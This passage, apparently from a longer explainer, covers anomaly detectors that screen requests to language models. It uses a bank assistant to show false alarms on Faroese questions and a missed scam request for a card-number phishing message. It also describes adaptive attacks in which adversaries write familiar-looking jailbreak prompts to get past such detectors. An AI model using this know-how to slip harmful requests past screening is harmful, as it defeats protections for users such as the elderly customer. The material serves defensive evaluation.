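The small constant $\alpha$ gives transitions that never occurred a nonzero probability. The strangeness score is the average of $-\log p$ over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers.

Suppose $N(i)$ is 500 for a feature that responds to company takeovers, $D$ is 16,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.01. A transition to a feature for financial reports that occurred 40 times has a probability of about 0.06 and adds 2.8 to the total before averaging, while a transition that never occurred adds 11.1.

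Shaheen and Mendelson trained the detector on one section of a news collection and tested whether it detected articles from the other three. With the smaller Gemma model, the AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.98, while a method that compares the original model with a fine-tuned copy scored 0.73 to 0.82. Some of the misses were reasonable. When business news was the familiar section, the science and technology articles that looked most familiar included reports on computer companies' quarterly earnings. The detector's AUROC was only 0.739 on a set of requests that covers 150 narrow purposes, from banking to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to separate so many specific purposes.

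AP-OOD is designed for models with a narrower task, such as summarising news, where the training data is a usable reference. As an example of what can go wrong without a check, Hofmann and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise BBC articles that sometimes responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

Earlier detectors averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a text and measured the Mahalanobis distance of the result, but averaging can hide an anomaly. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar text has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average (0, 0). AP-OOD learns a direction $w$ and gives more weight to tokens that point that way:

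$$\bar z = \sum_s a_s z_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{e^{\beta w^\top z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta w^\top z_t}}$$

With $\beta = 0$, this is the ordinary average. With $\beta = 1$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the familiar text's first token gets 98% of the weight, and $w^\top \bar z$ is about 1.93. The unfamiliar text's tokens get equal weight, and $w^\top \bar z$ is 0. AP-OOD learns many directions like $w$, subtracts from each result the corresponding value for the whole training set, and adds up the squared differences.

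In the main tests, AP-OOD learned from 100,000 texts like those the summariser had trained on. It can also use examples of unfamiliar text, but doesn't need them. It missed 12.9% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, compared with 74.2% for the next-best method and 92.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. On translation, it missed 70% of unfamiliar texts on average, even in the better of two setups. Hofmann and colleagues also tested it on recordings of machines, but not on harmful prompts.

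The tests of domain restriction likewise measured changes in subject or purpose, not harm. A harmful request about an in-scope subject could get through either detector.

### Two requests to a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank screens requests with a detector of this kind. It flags requests with a strangeness score above 0.80, a threshold that accepts 95% of harmless requests. A customer asks in Faroese how to replace a lost card. The reference examples contain almost no Faroese, so the request scores 0.93 and the detector raises a false alarm. Another user asks in everyday English for a friendly message, written as if from the bank, that asks an elderly customer to confirm her card number. The bank's real messages to customers use similar words, so the request scores 0.30 and the detector misses it.

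No threshold fixes both errors, because the score measures resemblance to past requests and the harmless request here is less familiar than the scam. Raising the threshold above 0.93 would let the Faroese question through, but also more attacks. Lowering it below 0.30 would catch the scam, but would still block the Faroese question, along with a large share of ordinary customers.

An acceptable overall false-alarm rate can also hide a very high rate for a small group. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 harmless requests, 100 of them in Faroese, and the detector flags 80 of those and 420 of the rest. The overall rate is 5%, but the rate for Faroese requests is 80%. The same could happen to a customer with a specialist question about inheritance law. Shaheen and Mendelson warn that their method may reject some user groups and topics more often than others, and they recommend using representative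 requests to set the threshold and monitoring errors over time. Where attacks are rare, most alarms will be false anyway, as in the first section's example with 5,090 alarms.

The bank could add Faroese requests to its reference examples. It may not need many, since T3 performed well on most benchmarks with only 500 safe prompts. But the new examples would also make harmful requests in Faroese look more familiar.

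Detecting the scam request requires evidence about harm as well as familiarity. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) compares each prompt's distance to typical harmful prompts with its distance to typical harmless ones. Qiu and Li's method beat a version of Llama Guard by 0.173 to 0.310 AUROC on four benchmarks, after they had adapted it to each benchmark. A detector like this could flag the scam if its harmful examples included similar scams. It therefore needs labelled examples of harm, which T3 was designed to do without.

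### Adversaries who aim to look familiar

The user who asked for the scam message may not have been trying to evade the detector, but an adversary who knows that a service screens for unusual inputs can write familiar-looking ones. This is a more serious problem than a new insect species or a broken rain gauge, because neither of those adapts to the detector.

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 46 harmful prompts that other researchers had rewritten to look harmless, and it missed only two. The result is encouraging, but those researchers hadn't designed the prompts to evade T3. The test also included no harmless prompts written in the same style, so T3 may have flagged the prompts for their style.

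An adaptive evaluation tests a detector against attacks designed specifically for it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, ran such tests with attackers who had full knowledge of the detector and the model. One earlier detector caught almost none of the attacks designed against it, while their own detector, MTK, caught 85%. MTK tracks which harmless prompts are nearest to a new prompt at each layer of the model, and applies an isolation forest trained only on harmless prompts.

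In ordinary tests, MTK caught 95% of attacks and falsely flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. It falsely flagged 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. The adaptive result comes from an older open model. A detector that catches 85% of attacks may not be enough on its own. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of evading it, an attacker would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one of ten prompts past it. The model might still refuse that prompt, and the service could block the user after the first few alarms.

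Defenders reply that screening is only one layer of protection. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these defences, covers checks on prompts, on the model's internal activity and on its responses before the user receives them. It also describes methods that rewrite prompts or add safety instructions. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using T3 as a fast first check and a slower, reasoning-based method for prompts near the boundary. Shaheen and Mendelson recommend adding policy filters, and human review for high-stakes actions.

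The bank could therefore send flagged requests to a slower check instead of refusing them, and someone who reads Faroese could approve the question about the lost card. The scam request wouldn't reach that check, because the detector doesn't flag it. To stop the scam request, the bank would need a check for harm that runs on every request or every reply.
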